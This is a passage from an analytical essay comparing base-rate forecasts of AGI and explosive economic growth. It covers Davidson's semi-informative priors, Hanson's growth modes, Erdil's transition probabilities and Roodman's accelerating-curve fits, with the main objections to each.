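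Davidson checks the method against other exciting technologies. If AGI is given a reasonable chance because scientists are trying to build it, their other ambitious projects should be given one too. He supposes that scientists were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expects an average of fewer than 0.5 to arrive per decade. If all ten had AGI's history and a first-trial probability of 1/100, the formula would give about 0.6 per decade, so 1/100 is already slightly too high. But both the ten and the 0.5 are guesses, and he puts little weight on the result.

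The reference class of mathematical conjectures has the best data. AI Impacts collected notable conjectures without selecting them for difficulty, and found that an open one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Davidson doubts that proving a theorem resembles building AGI, so he gives this class the least weight. One of his reviewers, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, thought the data more relevant than Davidson did, because AGI might depend on a breakthrough and the conjectures show how often breakthroughs happen.

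From all this Davidson chose a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability, with a best guess of about 1/300, and he accepted that a reasonable person's estimate could be three or more times higher or lower. His reviewers, including Halpern, Robin Hanson and the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, proposed other classes. One was humanity's wildest ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, predicting the future, making cheap gold from lead and flying to the moon. Only the moon flight has happened, so this class would lower the estimate, much as taw's class of failed prophecies did. Another was the time between the idea of a technology and its realisation, such as the time between Charles Babbage's designs for a computer and Alan Turing's work.

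### Two clocks for transformative technology

Transformative technologies are the reference class closest to a singularity, and their base rate depends almost entirely on the units a forecaster uses to measure history. Davidson counts two members of this class: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two in 10,000 years is a yearly chance of 0.02 percent. At that rate, the chance of another between the end of 2026 and 2100 is about 1.5 percent.

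Technology now changes much more in a year than it did in the Stone Age, so he does not weight all years equally. He assumes instead that a year in which technology improves by 2 percent is twice as likely to bring a transformation as a year in which it improves by 1 percent. The calculation uses an estimate that all the technological progress in human history would take only about 80 to 260 years at the modern pace. If two transformations occurred in that much progress, the yearly chance in modern times is between 1/130 and 1/40. If the pace stays the same, the probability of another transformation in the next 74 years is about 44 percent at the lower rate and 85 percent at the higher one.

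The same two events therefore give 1.5 percent or 85 percent, depending on whether the estimate is scaled by years or by progress. Scaling by progress seems the better choice, since a thousand years of nearly static technology probably offered less opportunity for a transformation than a thousand years of modern research would. But the 85 percent estimate fits recent history poorly. At its rate of 1 in 40 a year, there would have been an 83 percent chance of a third transformation between 1957 and 2026. Someone who thinks computers were that transformation can say it happened, but she then has three events in her class and an even higher rate. With only two or three events, nobody can test whether transformations really keep pace with general progress.

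These chances also cover transformations other than AGI, so Davidson uses the rate as an upper limit for AGI. His full report takes the cautious end, 1/130, as the highest first-trial probability consistent with this reference class, and his summary rounds it up to 1/100.

How we define a trial also determines how much ancient failures should count. People have tried to lighten their work since society began, so a skeptic could start counting failures in 5000 BC. With one trial per calendar year and a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting then cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 4 percent to 0.2 percent. But if each year counts in proportion to its technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 contains only about 139 trials, and the chance is still about 3 percent.

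### The same calculation from the end of 2026

Davidson's figures date from the end of 2020, nearly six years ago. The calendar-year version can be updated to the end of 2026, when there will have been 70 failed trials, with 74 left before the end of 2100. The chance of at least one success in those 74 is 74 / (*m* + 143). The last two columns of the table are calculated from his formula.

| First-trial probability | Within 100 years of the start | By 2100, from the end of 2020 | By 2100, from the end of 2026 |
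|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 55% | 51% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 33% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 18% | 17% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 7% | 6.5% |

The six extra years lower every figure by about 7.5 percent of its value. Someone who started with 1/300 should have moved from 18 to 17 percent, a change much smaller than the error in an estimate this rough. The choice between 1/100 and 1/1,000, which arithmetic can't settle, changes the answer almost fivefold.

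The calculation assumes that AGI has not arrived. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it had, because language models can handle such a wide range of subjects and tasks. Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of the term, since a system can be very general without meeting Davidson's standard for ability and cost. But as AI systems come closer to that standard, it becomes harder to record a clear yes or no, which the whole method depends on. Anyone who thinks AI already meets the standard can skip the table and consider whether AGI leads to a singularity.

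### Counting researchers and computation

In a quickly growing field, each year of research involves more effort than the last, so Davidson also counted trials by the number of AI researchers and by the computation used to train the largest AI systems.

If each researcher-year counted as one trial, recent years would far outweigh all earlier ones. Davidson thought this ignored diminishing returns, since later discoveries usually take more work. In his version, equal percentage increases in accumulated research have the same chance of producing AGI, so going from 100 to 200 researcher-years counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. He then set the scale so that a field growing at a typical 4 percent a year gets one trial a year and a field growing at 8 percent gets two.

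His preferred estimate for AI was 11 percent, the average yearly growth in peer-reviewed papers over twenty years in the 2019 edition of the AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University. Estimates from other sources ranged from 3 to 21 percent. At 11 percent, AI gets nearly three trials a year, and the central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4 to 8 percent. The assumption has held up fairly well. The 2025 edition counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, an average growth of 9 percent a year.

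Davidson needed a way to convert increases in computation into equivalent increases in human research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given score on an image recognition test by a factor of 44 over seven years. If accumulated research doubled over those years, one doubling of research was equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computation. Davidson rounded this to five, so a 20 percent increase in computation counts as one trial.

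He also tried basing the estimate on the human brain. In one version, AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by the time developers train a system with as much computation as a brain performs in its first thirty years, about 10²⁴ operations. Another version uses the computation performed by all the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors, about 10⁴¹ operations. He doesn't literally believe either assumption, and he thinks the lifetime figure is probably too low and the evolutionary one too high. Combining these approaches gave him a central estimate of 15 percent for AGI by 2036.

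This estimate depends on how much developers spend. In 2020 the most expensive training run he knew of was for the language model GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million. He assumed that the largest run would cost $1 billion by 2036 in his central case and $100 million in his cautious one, and that a dollar would buy a hundred times more computation by then. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Developers therefore reached the cautious figure thirteen years early, and the central figure no longer seems bold because it is only ten times larger.

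Higher peak spending would raise the forecast for 2100 only slightly. By the 20 percent rule, about 220 trials had failed by 2020, and his central assumptions allow for about 150 more by 2100. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this gives about a 23 percent chance of AGI by 2100. If spending peaked at $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the chance would rise to about 25 percent. Each trial requires a fixed percentage increase, so the hundredfold difference in spending adds only 25 trials.

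### Weighing the rival rules

Davidson's several rules gave different results, so he assigned each an initial weight and then adjusted the weights to reflect that AGI had not arrived by 2020. Rules that had given a high probability to AGI by then lost weight.

Suppose a forecaster starts with equal confidence in Laplace's rule and in the calendar-year rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The chance of 64 failures in a row was only 1/65, or 1.5 percent, under Laplace's rule and 82 percent under the other. She should now place less than 2 percent of her confidence in Laplace's rule. The failures also make it more likely that nobody can ever build AGI, since failure would then have been certain.

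Davidson made three sets of choices, which he regards as a low, a central and a high estimate.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar years) | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
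| Yearly growth in research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Largest training run by 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high case also starts most of its counts around 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, so it leaves out most of the earlier failures.

The extra rules double the central estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 percent, but they barely change the estimate for 2100, which is 20 percent compared with 18 percent from counting calendar years alone. Rules that count something growing faster than calendar time raise the 2100 estimate, but they also made AGI more likely before 2020, so they lose more weight because it had not arrived by then. The possibility that AGI is impossible lowers the average further. Davidson set the initial weights by intuition and calls many of his inputs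 highly subjective. His range of 5 to 35 percent comes from choices he finds reasonable, and he leaves room for others to choose differently.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the framework treats research as a lottery with one draw a year. One reader of Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), which explains the framework with diagrams, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" of AI research, let alone to give it a probability that determines those of all later trials. The formula also implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any year since, which few people would believe.

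Davidson answered by testing models in which AGI needs several separate achievements. The yearly chance of completing them all starts very low, rises, and later slowly declines. When he set these models to give the same chance of success in the first hundred years as his simple model, the yearly chances agreed to within a factor of two after a few decades. The more complicated models made AGI by 2036 slightly more likely, because with the hundred-year total fixed, a lower chance in the early years means a higher chance later. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, for example, requiring two achievements instead of one raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 percent.

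The agreement depends on not knowing how many achievements are still missing. Under these models, only one might remain. A forecaster who is confident that AGI needs many independent breakthroughs, most of them still to come, can reach a much lower estimate. Davidson thinks this position deserves some weight but not confidence. His reply shows that the lottery is a harmless simplification for someone with no opinion on what is missing, but few AI forecasters lack such an opinion.

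Halpern called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He worried about factors nobody had thought to include. For example, a government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from getting AGI first. Either event would change the chance of success from then on. He suspected ten clever people would come up with many more such factors. Davidson conceded that the report probably leaves out such "unknown unknowns" and should count as one perspective.

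Halpern mainly objected to summarizing such deep uncertainty in a single probability. We may give heads a 50 percent chance both for a coin we know to be fair and for one we know nothing about, even though we know much more about the first. He wanted a set of weighted probability distributions and a decision rule that doesn't combine them into one number.

Davidson showed with a small example that this can matter. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is always worth 1. Of five equally weighted distributions, four put AGI far away and one puts it near. Investing is then worth 3/5 on average, so someone who maximises the average won't invest. But compared with the better choice, not investing loses 2 if AGI is near, while investing loses at most 1, so someone who wants to avoid the larger regret should invest. Davidson said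 that he had started with the simplest version of the analysis, and that comparing ways of deciding would also require him to estimate the value of different actions. This is a fair answer for a forecast, but it means that his central 20 percent shouldn't be treated like the 20 percent of a well-tested weather forecast.

Hanson began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by writing that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear in the abstract and introduction, so a reader who trusts the authors can skip the rest. In less ideal papers, he wrote, the key assumptions are scattered and the reader has to search for them. Davidson's figures for 2100 are an example, because the summary gives the assumptions behind them mainly in the notes. Davidson assumes that after 2036 research grows by 4.3 percent a year, spending on the largest training run stays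 constant, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years. These assumptions cover 64 of the 80 years in the forecast and imply a field about eighty times larger in 2100 than in 2020. Halpern pointed out that if the number of researchers kept growing at a constant rate, it would eventually exceed the number of people.

Davidson regards leaving out other evidence as a key limitation of his approach. He asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly note with the number of researchers, the amount of computation and the news that nobody had built AGI. This person would not know what AI systems can do or how fast they are improving, which many people consider the best evidence. In 2021, Davidson thought this evidence should lower the near-term figures, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. When he ruled out AGI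 before the end of 2028, the chance by 2036 fell by roughly half, while longer-range forecasts changed less. Most experts then underestimated the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023, so a forecaster correcting the figure today might reasonably raise it instead. The size of the correction depends on how much she thinks is still missing, which she can't infer from the number of failed years.

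## Counting past jumps in the rate of economic growth

Davidson's base rate from the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions depended on whether he measured history in years or in technological progress. Robin Hanson had already studied the same two events using a third measure, the number of times world output doubled between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he divided economic history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly constant interval. He asked when the next mode might begin and how fast the economy would grow in it.

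### Two million years of output

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so estimates of it start from population. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, and better tools or crops mainly led to more people. The economic historian Brad DeLong used this relation to estimate world output back to one million BC. Hanson used DeLong's series but replaced its oldest figures, which came from a single 1960 article, with newer estimates that start at about 10,000 people two million years ago. His series has 54 data points and measures output by the number of people it could support at subsistence. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he was the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long period.

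Finney (2000) pointed out in a mailing list post, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, that DeLong had included in the series an extra factor of four, or two doublings, since 1800 to allow for better products.

Hanson looked for a few exponential curves whose sum would match the series, and he needed four. A slow-growing curve that starts high dominates the sum at first, until a faster-growing curve that starts very low overtakes it and the total then grows at the faster rate.

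| Mode | Doubling time | Largest term from | Doublings of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.7 | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 7.5 | about 270 times |
| No obvious name | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 | about 15 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | more than 6.3 by 2000 | about 4 times |

The third mode is awkward because it corresponds to no known way of life. Hanson thought that it only served to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough. He therefore tried another way of combining an old mode *x* with a new mode *y*, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

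(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

If *a* is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If *a* is very large, the result is the larger of the two, so the economy switches abruptly. As *a* falls towards zero, the switch gets slower.

With this formula, three modes fitted the data slightly better than four had before. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the foraging mode, every 909 years in the farming mode, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. World output doubled 8.9 times in the foraging era and 7.6 times in the farming era. The value of *a* was 2.4 for the change to farming, which indicates a sharp switch. This makes sense because farmers and foragers competed for the same land. The change to industry was more gradual, with a value of only 0.094. Hanson attributed this to better farming freeing workers for industry while industry improved farming. On this account, the change to industry reached its halfway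 point only in 2020, which is why the economy of 2000 took about 15 years to double rather than 6.3.

### Dates and speeds for the next mode

Hanson treated past growth modes as a sample from which to forecast the next one. In the three-mode version, each mode was roughly 150 to 240 times faster than the one before (for foraging, he used the growth of animal brains as the earlier mode). Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time of the world economy from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The four-mode version includes two much smaller jumps, so its forecast doubling times range from less than three weeks to four years. At the slow end, output would grow by about 19 percent a year, which would be unprecedented but still below Davidson's 30 percent threshold for explosive growth.

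The dates are less consistent. If the industrial mode brings as many doublings as one of the earlier modes did, the four-mode version puts the next transition in 1963, 2032 or 2066, and the three-mode version puts it in 1976 or 1996. Three of those five dates had passed before Hanson published them. He also tried counting the doublings of each mode's own curve while it dominated, instead of the doublings of total output it added, and got 2067 and 2075. He concluded that a new mode would probably appear within a century. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, he wrote more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" one might appear.

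In his example of such a transition, the new mode first has a noticeable effect on growth in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. Even a much slower mode would not last long. If output doubled every two years, it would double twenty times in forty years, which is more doublings than in any era so far.

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow by a factor of 35, close to the actual factor of 37. The three-mode version, which he preferred, predicted a factor of only 22, mainly because it put the halfway point of the change to industry around 2060. No new mode began during the century tested, so the test can't show whether either version can predict one.

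Hanson's formula sets the growth rate at the halfway point of a transition to the average of the old and new rates, which gives 5 to 6 percent a year for 2020. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 2000, or nearly 4 percent with DeLong's allowance for better products. The three-mode version of the formula, which produces the forecast of a doubling time of weeks, has therefore overestimated growth in the current era.

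### Hanson's estimates of 1998 and 2008

Two years earlier, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had reached a much later date by examining how much of their returns people reinvest. Investors want a return that covers their impatience, which he put at 3 percent a year, plus the growth rate of consumption per person. The economy's total growth rate is that return multiplied by a savings fraction, which he adjusted for the benefits that investments bring to other people. From historical growth rates he inferred that this fraction had risen from 13 percent in 1750 to 34 percent in 1825, 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995.

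Faster growth raises the return that investors require, and a higher return speeds up growth again, so growth becomes explosive as the savings fraction approaches 100 percent. In Hanson's equations, with population growth held at its 1995 rate, consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year at a savings fraction of 68 percent, by 13 percent at 90 percent, and by 29 percent at 95 percent. When Hanson wrote, the fraction had risen fairly steadily for two centuries and seemed likely to approach 100 percent around 2150.

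Hanson published this estimate in June 1998. In the same month, he announced his first draft on growth modes in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998). The draft suggested a faster growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. His two dates were about a century apart, though he based both on long-run economic statistics.

The two arguments also seem to conflict. The savings paper argued that no single technology was likely to bring very fast growth, because other inputs would hold production back. For example, computers were getting cheaper very quickly, but training people to use them well was not. Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, wondered how Hanson reconciled this with his later forecasts. The 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum contains a possible answer. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly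 to wages, so machines that could replace human labour would remove the largest bottleneck. But this answer relies on the particular effects of machine intelligence, which can't be inferred from the pattern of past eras.

In that essay, Hanson rounded the number of doublings to nine for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry. By this count, the next transition already seems overdue. He now put the last two jumps in the growth rate at 60 to 250 times, and another jump of that size would give a doubling time of a week to a month. He noted that the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries, each less than a single doubling time in the old era.

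The 2000 paper used the growth of animal brains only for comparison, but in 2008 Hanson counted it as an era. His June 2008 post, which Yudkowsky quotes in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, lists "perhaps four" transitions: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, then farming and industry. Before humans appeared, the largest brains doubled in size about 16 times, once every 34 million years. Hanson calculated that the industrial era will end around 2075 if it also lasts for 16 doublings.

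That date requires the six remaining doublings to take about 11 years each. At 20 years each, they would last until 2128. It is also unclear why the number of times brains doubled in size should be evidence of how long an economy grows at a steady rate, and Hanson had written in 2000 that the two are not directly comparable.

### Erdil's probabilities

In 2022 the forecaster Ege Erdil used Hanson's figures to calculate a probability rather than a date, in an entry for an essay contest on AI progress at the forecasting site Metaculus. He called each change from one era to the next a "phase transition".

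Erdil's preferred model assumes that an era is equally likely to end during any doubling of output, however long it has already lasted. The lengths of eras then follow an exponential distribution. If eras end at a rate λ per doubling, the chance that the present one lasts for *d* more doublings is e^(−λ*d*). Since λ is unknown, he began with a standard prior that spreads its weight evenly over orders of magnitude, so that an average length of 1 to 10 doublings is as likely as one of 10 to 100.

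He then updated this prior on the two completed eras, which he took to have lasted 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, and on the fact that the present era has lasted about 10 without ending. Altogether that makes 26.4 doublings in which two eras ended, or about one ending in every 13. Averaging over the values of λ that remain plausible, the chance that the present era ends within *d* more doublings is

P = 1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + *d*))²

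where the exponent 2 is the number of completed eras. For two more doublings the formula gives 13.6 percent, which agrees with the 14 percent that Erdil read from his simulation. He put the present doubling time at about 20 years. There are therefore about 3.7 doublings between 2026 and 2100, and the chance of a transition in that time is about 23 percent. This last figure is arithmetic from his set-up and not a forecast that he published.

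In the model, an old era is no more likely to end than a young one, so the present era is not overdue. The similar lengths of the two earlier eras, 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, are very weak evidence that eras have a typical length and that the present one, at ten doublings, should be close to its end. That evidence becomes weaker the longer the present era lasts.

Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which allows a few eras to be enormously longer than the rest. The calculation is nearly the same, but it uses the natural logarithm of one plus each era's length instead of the length itself. The chance of a transition by 2100 is then only about 8 percent. Under this model, there are even odds that the present era will last at least another 175 doublings, or 3,500 years at the present pace. By then, output would be more than 10⁵² times what it is today. Erdil rejected the model because physical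 limits would probably prevent such growth. The objection is sound, but ruling out every future longer than 175 doublings would only double the chance by 2100 to about 16 percent, which is still below the earlier figure.

The next table shows how the result changes with other inputs. All its figures are arithmetic from Erdil's set-up.

| Assumption | Chance of a transition by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Exponential lengths, output doubles every 20 years | 23% |
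| The same, output doubles every 15 years | 29% |
| The same, output doubles every 30 years | 16% |
| Farming as the only completed era | 17% |
| Animal brains as a third completed era | 22% |
| Pareto lengths, output doubles every 20 years | 8% |

Including Hanson's extra era makes almost no difference to this estimate, although it moved his own date by decades, because it adds 16 doublings as well as one more end of an era. The future growth rate matters more. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than in proportion to its current level. If output does the same, each doubling will take longer than the last, so fewer will occur before 2100. The assumption of a constant doubling time within each era would also be wrong.

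The method would have given little warning of the Industrial Revolution. A forecaster in 1700 could draw on only one completed era, foraging, and a farming era that had lasted about 7.5 doublings. Erdil's formula, with an exponent of 1, would have given farming a 0.6 percent chance of ending in the next 90 years. Watching the economy may not give much warning of the next transition either. Erdil estimates that signs of past transitions appeared less than half a doubling time in advance. At today's pace that is less than ten years, so he gives little weight to the lack of visible acceleration now.

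The formula estimates the chance of a transition to a much faster economy, whatever the cause. Erdil thought that if such a transition occurs in the next hundred years or so, there is a 65 percent chance that AI will cause it. He assigned the other 35 percent to technologies that nobody can yet foresee, since people in 1400 had no reason to expect that industry would dominate the next era. Multiplying the formula's estimate by 65 percent gives about a 15 percent chance of an AI-driven transition by 2100. He used the outside view as a starting point, and strong enough evidence about AI could change his estimate.

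### How solid the eras are

The foraging era is one of Erdil's two completed cases, but there is almost no direct evidence about its economy. Hanson's only figures for the period before 10,000 BC are population estimates of about 10,000 people at two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The anthropologists he cites used genetic evidence and could not reject steady exponential growth over this period, which is weaker than finding evidence for it.

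DeLong (2026) now counts 75,000 years from 10,000 foragers to the present in *WEEK 2*, the notes for a graduate course in economic history. Both figures for the starting population could be right if the population rose and then collapsed in between, but then growth in the foraging era was not steady. If the 10,000 foragers of 75,000 years ago became the 4 million people Hanson assumes at the start of farming, output still doubled between eight and nine times, but each doubling took about 7,000 years instead of more than 200,000.

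This barely affects Erdil's probability, which depends only on the number of doublings, but it greatly changes Hanson's forecast of speed. The farming economy would have grown about eight times as fast as the foraging economy, instead of about 250 times. A similar jump today would cut the doubling time of the world economy from 15 years to about two years, which is still fast enough for explosive growth but far slower than doubling every two weeks.

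In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson conceded that the data on the animal, foraging and early farming eras are poor, and proposed an archaeological test instead. If foraging was a single growth mode, the sudden revolution in human behaviour that many archaeologists once placed 50,000 years ago should not have happened. He cited stone-tipped spears that were 200,000 years older than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they would be equally unsurprising if growth had accelerated gradually all along, without separate modes.

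The industrial era is also hard to measure. Without DeLong's allowance for better products, it has lasted about eight doublings instead of ten, and its end no longer looks overdue by Hanson's count. Leaving out the allowance would raise Erdil's result only slightly, from 23 to 25 percent.

Even perfect data would cover only two completed eras. One reader of Erdil's essay objected that calling them "phases" makes three loosely related periods sound as if a single law produced them, and that nobody should extrapolate from two points. Erdil agreed that the evidence was scant, but replied that he had used only the number of doublings in each era and had not claimed a common cause. He also argued that forecasters who expect present growth to continue are relying on a model too, one that fits the last several thousand years badly. He added that the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion of animal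 species and the emergence of general intelligence also look like abrupt changes, but he left them out of the calculation because he considered them too poorly understood.

The reply works against anyone who assigns a new growth mode a probability near zero, but it gives less support to 23 percent in particular. The formula allows for the chance that two eras are an unrepresentative sample, but not for the chance that they are irrelevant to what happens next. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any pattern in their timing or speed, although he accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do. Hanson had suggested that each new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This would explain why the modes came one after another, but not why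 the thresholds should be about eight doublings apart.

Both completed eras also ended in faster growth, so Erdil's formula counts every ending as an acceleration. The industrial era could end in stagnation or decline instead. Hanson wrote that the economy might be approaching fundamental limits, with no faster mode to follow, but neither he nor Erdil lowered the forecast to account for this.

The most damaging objection is that the Industrial Revolution may not have been a distinct jump. Hanson's four-mode version needed an extra mode to make the transition gradual enough, and his three-mode version stretched the transition past 2020. Both versions have eight adjustable numbers, so their close fit to 54 data points is unsurprising. A commenter on Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a formal model of the same history, doubted that fancy mathematics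 adds much to a verbal debate when the data are so bad.

Erdil first answered that the change looks slow in world figures only because it began in Britain and the Netherlands and reached other countries at different times. A critic then cited estimates that British output grew by an average of 0.6 percent a year between 1476 and 1781, and by about 2 percent a year from then until the early twentieth century. At 0.6 percent, output doubles in about 115 years, some eight times faster than in Hanson's farming mode. This growth also began three centuries before the factories, whereas Erdil had dated the start of the transition to the first half of the seventeenth century. He accepted that the British figures were evidence against separate phases and for a smoother account, such as a single curve of continuous acceleration, and said the picture was less clear than he had thought. He still didn't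 trust such a curve to forecast a sudden jump in the next 50 or 100 years.

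## Fitting one accelerating curve to world output

The British figures that troubled Erdil fit better with an account of history in which growth speeds up gradually as the economy gets larger. Several researchers have fitted a single curve of this kind to two thousand years or more of data. If the curve continues, population or output becomes infinite on a particular date.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

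Let *Y* be the size of the economy, or of the population, at time *t*. The curve comes from the equation

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1 + *b*)

The left side is how much *Y* grows per year. On the right, *a* is a positive constant that sets the pace, and *b* measures how strongly size affects growth. Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the growth rate, *aY*ᵇ. If *b* is zero, the growth rate is always *a*, so *Y* grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals without ever becoming infinite. If *b* is positive, the growth rate rises along with *Y*.

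To solve the equation, put everything that contains *Y* on one side, which gives *Y*^(−1 − *b*) d*Y* = *a* d*t*, and integrate from a starting size *Y*₀ at time zero:

*Y*⁻ᵇ = *Y*₀⁻ᵇ − *abt*

The right side shrinks by the same amount every year and reaches zero at time

*T* = 1 / (*abY*₀ᵇ)

Since *Y*⁻ᵇ is one divided by *Y*ᵇ, it can reach zero only if *Y* becomes infinite. This holds for any positive *b*, however small.

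In the formula for *T*, *aY*₀ᵇ is the initial growth rate, so the time until output becomes infinite is one divided by the product of *b* and the present growth rate. With growth of 3 percent a year and a *b* of 0.55, that is about 61 years. The first doubling takes about 19 years, the next 13 and the one after that 9. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 61 years, as they did into four years for computing speed in Chalmers's example. Growth passes Davidson's threshold of 30 percent a year about seven years before output becomes infinite, so a forecast of infinite output also implies explosive growth slightly earlier.

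### The doomsday of November 2026

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published the first such forecast in *Science*. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) retraces their reasoning. Exponential growth suits a population whose members don't affect one another. If two separate groups each grow by 2 percent a year, so does the combined population. But people compete for resources and copy one another's inventions, so the size of a population should affect how fast it grows. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to estimates of world population over two thousand years, and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The Friday the 13th date suggests that they were at least partly joking.

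As of early October 2026, that day is about five weeks away, and population stopped following the curve long ago. Von Foerster's *b* was close to 1, so the annual growth rate should be roughly one divided by the number of years left. This gives 1.7 percent for 1968, when population was growing by 2.1 percent. On the curve, growth would have risen to nearly 4 percent in 2000 and 10 percent in 2016. Instead, actual growth peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half, to about 1 percent a year.

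The main reason is that people started having fewer children as they became richer. The average woman had about five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. One common explanation is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on each.

The failure refutes the assumption that a larger and richer population always grows faster. It doesn't refute the curve as a description of the previous two thousand years, and it is weak evidence about output, which can grow without more people. But it shows that extending such a curve is very risky. This one had fitted two thousand years of data, and population began to diverge from it within ten years of its publication.

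### More people, more ideas

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave the curve a better theoretical basis and extended the population data back a million years. He argued that people can share an idea without using it up, as when many farmers use the same plough design. A larger population has more people who might invent something, and everyone can benefit from what they invent. Better techniques produce more food, and as long as most people live near subsistence, more food leads to more people, who have more ideas in turn. Kremer estimated *b* at about 1.2 from data up to 1960, just before fertility began to fall worldwide.

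He also tested the idea on five regions that had developed in isolation. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. A match like this would happen by chance only once in 120 times, but something other than population could also explain it. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

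A numerical example that Roodman wrote for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) shows why shared ideas make growth accelerate. An economy starts with one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling the workers, machines and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, which doubles output. Doubling the technology makes both copies twice as productive, so output rises to four. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units of each input instead of one. Each input triples from two to six, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the generation after that, output would rise 49-fold.

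The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, avoids this by assuming that technology and the number of workers grow at fixed rates regardless of output. Output therefore settles into steady growth, but only because the model assumes steady growth in technology. Solow knew how strange the alternative looks. He once joked about the difference between a quantity exceeding any bound eventually and exceeding any stated bound "before Christmas".

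### Roodman's forecast of 2047

Roodman fitted the curve to world output since 10,000 BC. His series begins at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is four million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. Unlike Hanson, he rejected the extra factor of four that DeLong used to account for better products since 1800, because products had also improved before 1800 and nobody knows by how much.

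Roodman added two terms to the equation. One allows for a constant rate of decay, as when people forget skills. The other adds a random shock at every moment, and for this he used mathematics that economists developed to price financial options. A shock changes everything that follows it, so a plague in the Bronze Age might delay an industrial revolution by centuries. He could then simulate thousands of alternative histories that all start from the same point. In one of the twenty he plotted, output becomes infinite before 3000 BC, while in others it is still finite in AD 5000.

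From this series he estimated *b* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When he simulated growth from 2019 onward, output reached infinity by 2047 in half of the runs, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. If the equation is correct, the chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The equation may be wrong, so this isn't the probability that the world economy will avoid an explosion.

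The date changes with the data:

| Data used | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC, with one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, with early output lowered to allow for error | 2050 |
| The same, with early output raised to allow for error | 2043 |
| From 1 million BC, with one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BC, with one figure per year after 1950 | 2060 |
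| From 10,000 BC, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
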